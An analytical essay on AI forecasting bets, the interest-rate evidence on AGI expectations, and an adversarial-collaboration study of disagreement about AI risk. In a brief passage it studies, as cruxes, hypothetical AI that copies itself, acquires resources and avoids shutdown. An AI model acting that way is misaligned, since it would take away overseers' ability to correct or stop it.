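In *AI Bet!*, the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He relied on a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. In January 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that by January 30, 2029, an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan does the grading, so Barnett can appeal to another economist, who can throw out an unfair exam.

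Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, a clear A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen the answers, he gave it an exam from a brand-new course, and it got the highest mark in the class (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

Caplan did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right if an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam and the exams are independent. Its chance of getting at least five As is then 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 89%, which leaves Caplan 11%. If the chance of an A on each exam were 50%, in line with the even mix Caplan had first expected, Barnett would have had the 11% chance. The bet is still open, but Caplan has already written that "Base rates have clearly failed me". A win for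 Barnett would confirm that, but it would be little evidence about AGI, since an AI can pass exams without being able to do a job.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair.

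The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Three others are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. Marcus wins if AI fails at more than two tasks, so failure at these three alone would let him win even if AI had reached what many people would call AGI.

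The deadline for the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is a year away. In January 2025, before most of the progress that surprised forecasters, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. A panel of judges will have to decide many questions, including whether this September's solution to a Millennium Prize problem is a Nobel-quality discovery. Marcus and Brundage have also had to clarify the mathematics task, which requires AI to translate published proofs into a form that software can check. The AI must now succeed on 20 papers out of 20, but they left blank how much background reading each paper may require.

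People can also lose a bet because they chose the wrong test. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur before 2026, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One milestone was a score above 80% on every part of MMLU. One of the two later said that his timelines had been too long, but also that he had not noticed that existing trends would carry AI past the milestones. Barnett had bet on slower progress than one set of opponents expected and on faster progress than Caplan expected. An observer could not tell from either bet alone when he expected AGI.

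### What the odds and stakes reveal

In a much larger bet in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. This is close to a bet on Cotra's transformative AI, which she defined by growth of 20–30% a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. It also counts only human beings as population, even if official statistics include AI.

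At these odds the bet is fair if explosive growth has a 20% chance. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but their probabilities could be 25% and 15% or 90% and 1%.

Even that inference can fail, because money may matter less to the winners after AGI. MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000. Suppose someone making the same bet expects explosive growth to make everyone so rich that an extra dollar is worth only half as much to them. Winning is then worth $20,000 in today's terms, and the bet is fair only at a probability of one third. A person who gives explosive growth a 30% chance would refuse it, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they put the chance below 20%. Adjusting the payment for inflation, as the parties do, doesn't solve this, because the winner's wealth has changed as well as prices. (If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay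 a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which may or may not still need the money.)

Long bets also tie up money. Barnett paid Caplan $500 in advance, which would have grown to about $670 by 2029 at 5% a year. Moll, MacAskill and the others avoid this cost by setting no money aside, but they have to trust one another to pay.

Most stakes are too small to make the bettors think harder. In 2020 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet $400 for charity on whether US labour productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year over the decade, according to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας*. Marcus and Brundage have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charities. But both are also risking their public reputations, which probably matter more to them than the money.

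A bet with precise terms can also stop measuring what the two sides disagree about. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defined a crash partly by the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter noted that both companies had probably already passed the bet's revenue thresholds for 2026, so the crash side could no longer win, whatever happened in the rest of the year. Another commenter still thought a crash fairly likely.

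People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Paying first lets the pessimist have his winnings before the world ends, but it also makes the bet a loan, in this case at more than 19% a year above inflation. If a bank would lend Colburn the money at 10%, he would do better to borrow there however likely he thinks doom is, because he wouldn't have to repay either loan if the world ended. His acceptance shows that he is willing to defend his view in public, but it doesn't reveal what probability he assigns to doom.

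### Do interest rates show when investors expect AGI?

Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make a related argument about the whole economy. People who expect AI to make them much richer will want to spend some of that wealth now, so they will borrow more and save less. People who expect AI to kill them will also see little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. But real interest rates (rates after inflation) on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were radically underestimating it.

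A simplified calculation shows how much AGI would affect interest rates. Suppose that in 30 years people will spend 1.8 times as much as today without AGI and 20 times as much with it, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. A dollar in 30 years is then worth 1/1.8, or 0.55, of a dollar today without AGI, and 1/20, or 0.05, with it. If AGI has a 10% chance, the average is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.50. Lenders need to get back about 10% more after 30 years to make up for the difference between 0.55 and 0.50, which adds only 0.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate. The same method gives these increases:

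| Probability within 30 years | AGI makes people 20 times richer | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are fair evidence that investors as a group did not think AGI was more likely than not within 30 years. But government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move long-term rates by 0.3 points, so we can't infer from them whether investors gave it a 1% or a 10% chance. For the same reason, a rise in rates wouldn't prove that investors had started to expect AGI.

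Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth affect saving differently. If AGI only made today's goods more plentiful, people would have less reason to save. But if they expected it to produce something they badly wanted and could not yet buy, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford it. AGI would then raise interest rates by less than the table shows, or even lower them.

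The argument also depends on people acting on their beliefs about AI when they borrow and save, and Caplan's remark suggests that even the most worried people often don't. Professional traders might act on those beliefs instead, and they could profit before AGI arrives. If the real yield on a bond that makes one payment in 30 years rises from 2% to 5%, its price falls by 58%. A trader who bet against such bonds would therefore gain as soon as other investors became convinced, but could lose money for years before then.

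Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias answers that their advice to him was mostly optimistic about share prices. He bought Nvidia shares and did well, and he would also have done well by taking a job at Anthropic for its stock. These gains count in favor of people who expected rapid progress in AI, but they don't show that investors expect AGI, because a company can become very valuable by selling chips or software for much less capable AI.

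### Eight weeks with the other side

The parties to a bet must agree on a test, but they can disagree about what the result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered a more ambitious method, adversarial collaboration, out of frustration with opponents who talked past each other. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, decide what evidence would settle the dispute, jointly gather that evidence and publish the result whichever side it favours.

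In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues adapted this method after the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

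The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. These are the median answers to it and to some related questions:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
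| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

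As the third row shows, both the sceptics of AI risk and the concerned group thought something close to AGI very likely this century. Yet their forecasts for when AI would replace people as the main force in history were 405 years apart. They disagreed about how quickly AI would go far beyond human ability and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

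Opponents often keep their beliefs after a joint study, but not always. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated.

### What a crux is worth

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

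To value a crux, a forecaster needs to know how likely each answer is and how much it would change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it does not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two later estimates average 20%, as they must if she is consistent. The average size of the change is

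0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the crux's value with the logarithmic score. Alice currently expects a score of 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = −0.500. Learning the answer to the crux would raise this to −0.490 on average. If she knew whether the catastrophe would happen, she would score a perfect 0. The crux therefore provides about 0.010/0.500, or 2%, of the possible improvement, which is typical of the best 2030 cruxes for the concerned group.

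The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Such a finding would alarm sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry somewhat less.

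Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average more than 4% by 2030. Whether AI would solve new mathematics problems by 2030 was hardly a better crux. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), and it would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%. This year's mathematical results, which many forecasters got wrong, would therefore probably not have brought these groups closer.

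For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. The median sceptic's forecast would be 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. The concerned group's best question for 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. Learning from trusted colleagues is reasonable, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, no one will.

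Sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect any crux to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The participants considered each crux separately, so several surprises together might have more effect than the study suggests. Nobody knows whether people would change their minds as they predicted, either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts like these first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because only one of the two conditions comes true.

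### AI 2027 and its "normal" rival

In April 2025, the month in which *AI 2027* appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor published a rival forecast called *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to bring gradual improvement from year to year, as earlier technologies did. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to transform the world within a decade. That November the two sides published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agree on more than their forecasts suggest:

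- AI may still fail at routine real-world tasks through 2029, and be unsuitable where errors are unacceptable.
- Its economic effects will nevertheless be at least comparable to those of the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, so safety can't depend on training alone.
- AI should not control critical systems by itself or improve itself without monitoring.
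- Developers should be transparent and face independent audits, and governments need the capacity to follow what they are doing.
- The spread of useful AI through the economy is a good thing.

Most of these points are about policy, and people can support an audit without agreeing on a date for AGI. The first point is the most relevant to timelines. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that AI might still have trouble with routine tasks in 2029, which would count against their faster scenarios.

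The two sides are still far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims. Two of these can be tested now: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that strict "speed limits" constrain AI progress.

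The evidence so far is mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled counts against a strict speed limit, at least for well-specified tasks. Economic growth has not jumped, which fits slow diffusion, though AI companies' rapid revenue growth fits it less well. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain the most support if AI did most AI research without progress speeding up much further, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast rules that out. A year of 15% economic growth, the event on which Moll and MacAskill have bet, would be the strongest evidence against their view.

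According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also told an interviewer that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Those two years are nearly over. AI agents can now do many of the errands people would give such an assistant, so on a lenient reading his condition has been met. On a stricter reading, an assistant works only if its owner can stop checking on it, and Naam's figures from Google suggest that AI is not yet that reliable. Narayanan would have to say which reading he meant.

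### Taking part without a probability

Someone can name such a sign without giving a probability for AGI. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, refuses to take any claim about AI's future seriously until someone can show him the effects, but he still offered to bet that certain things will not have happened by February 14, 2029. He wins only if every condition of the bet holds, and *zeshen's Shortform* quotes some of them. US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, no official occupational category may have lost half its jobs, and inflation-adjusted output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level.

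This should suit followers of Popper, who judged theories by what they rule out. Deutsch, for example, could name something he thinks no AI will do before somebody explains general intelligence. If an AI then did it, he would have to revise his view, even without having given a date or a probability.

The conditions in deBoer's bet rule out very little. He would still win the part about output if it grew by more than 10% a year for three years. zeshen took his side on every quoted condition except the one about occupations, since some categories are small enough to lose half their jobs anyway. If deBoer is certain of winning and an opponent gives him a 90% chance, a win favours his view by only about 1.1 to 1. A win would count for more if he ruled out something his opponents expect. If they gave his conditions only a 40% chance, it would favour his view by 2.5 to 1.
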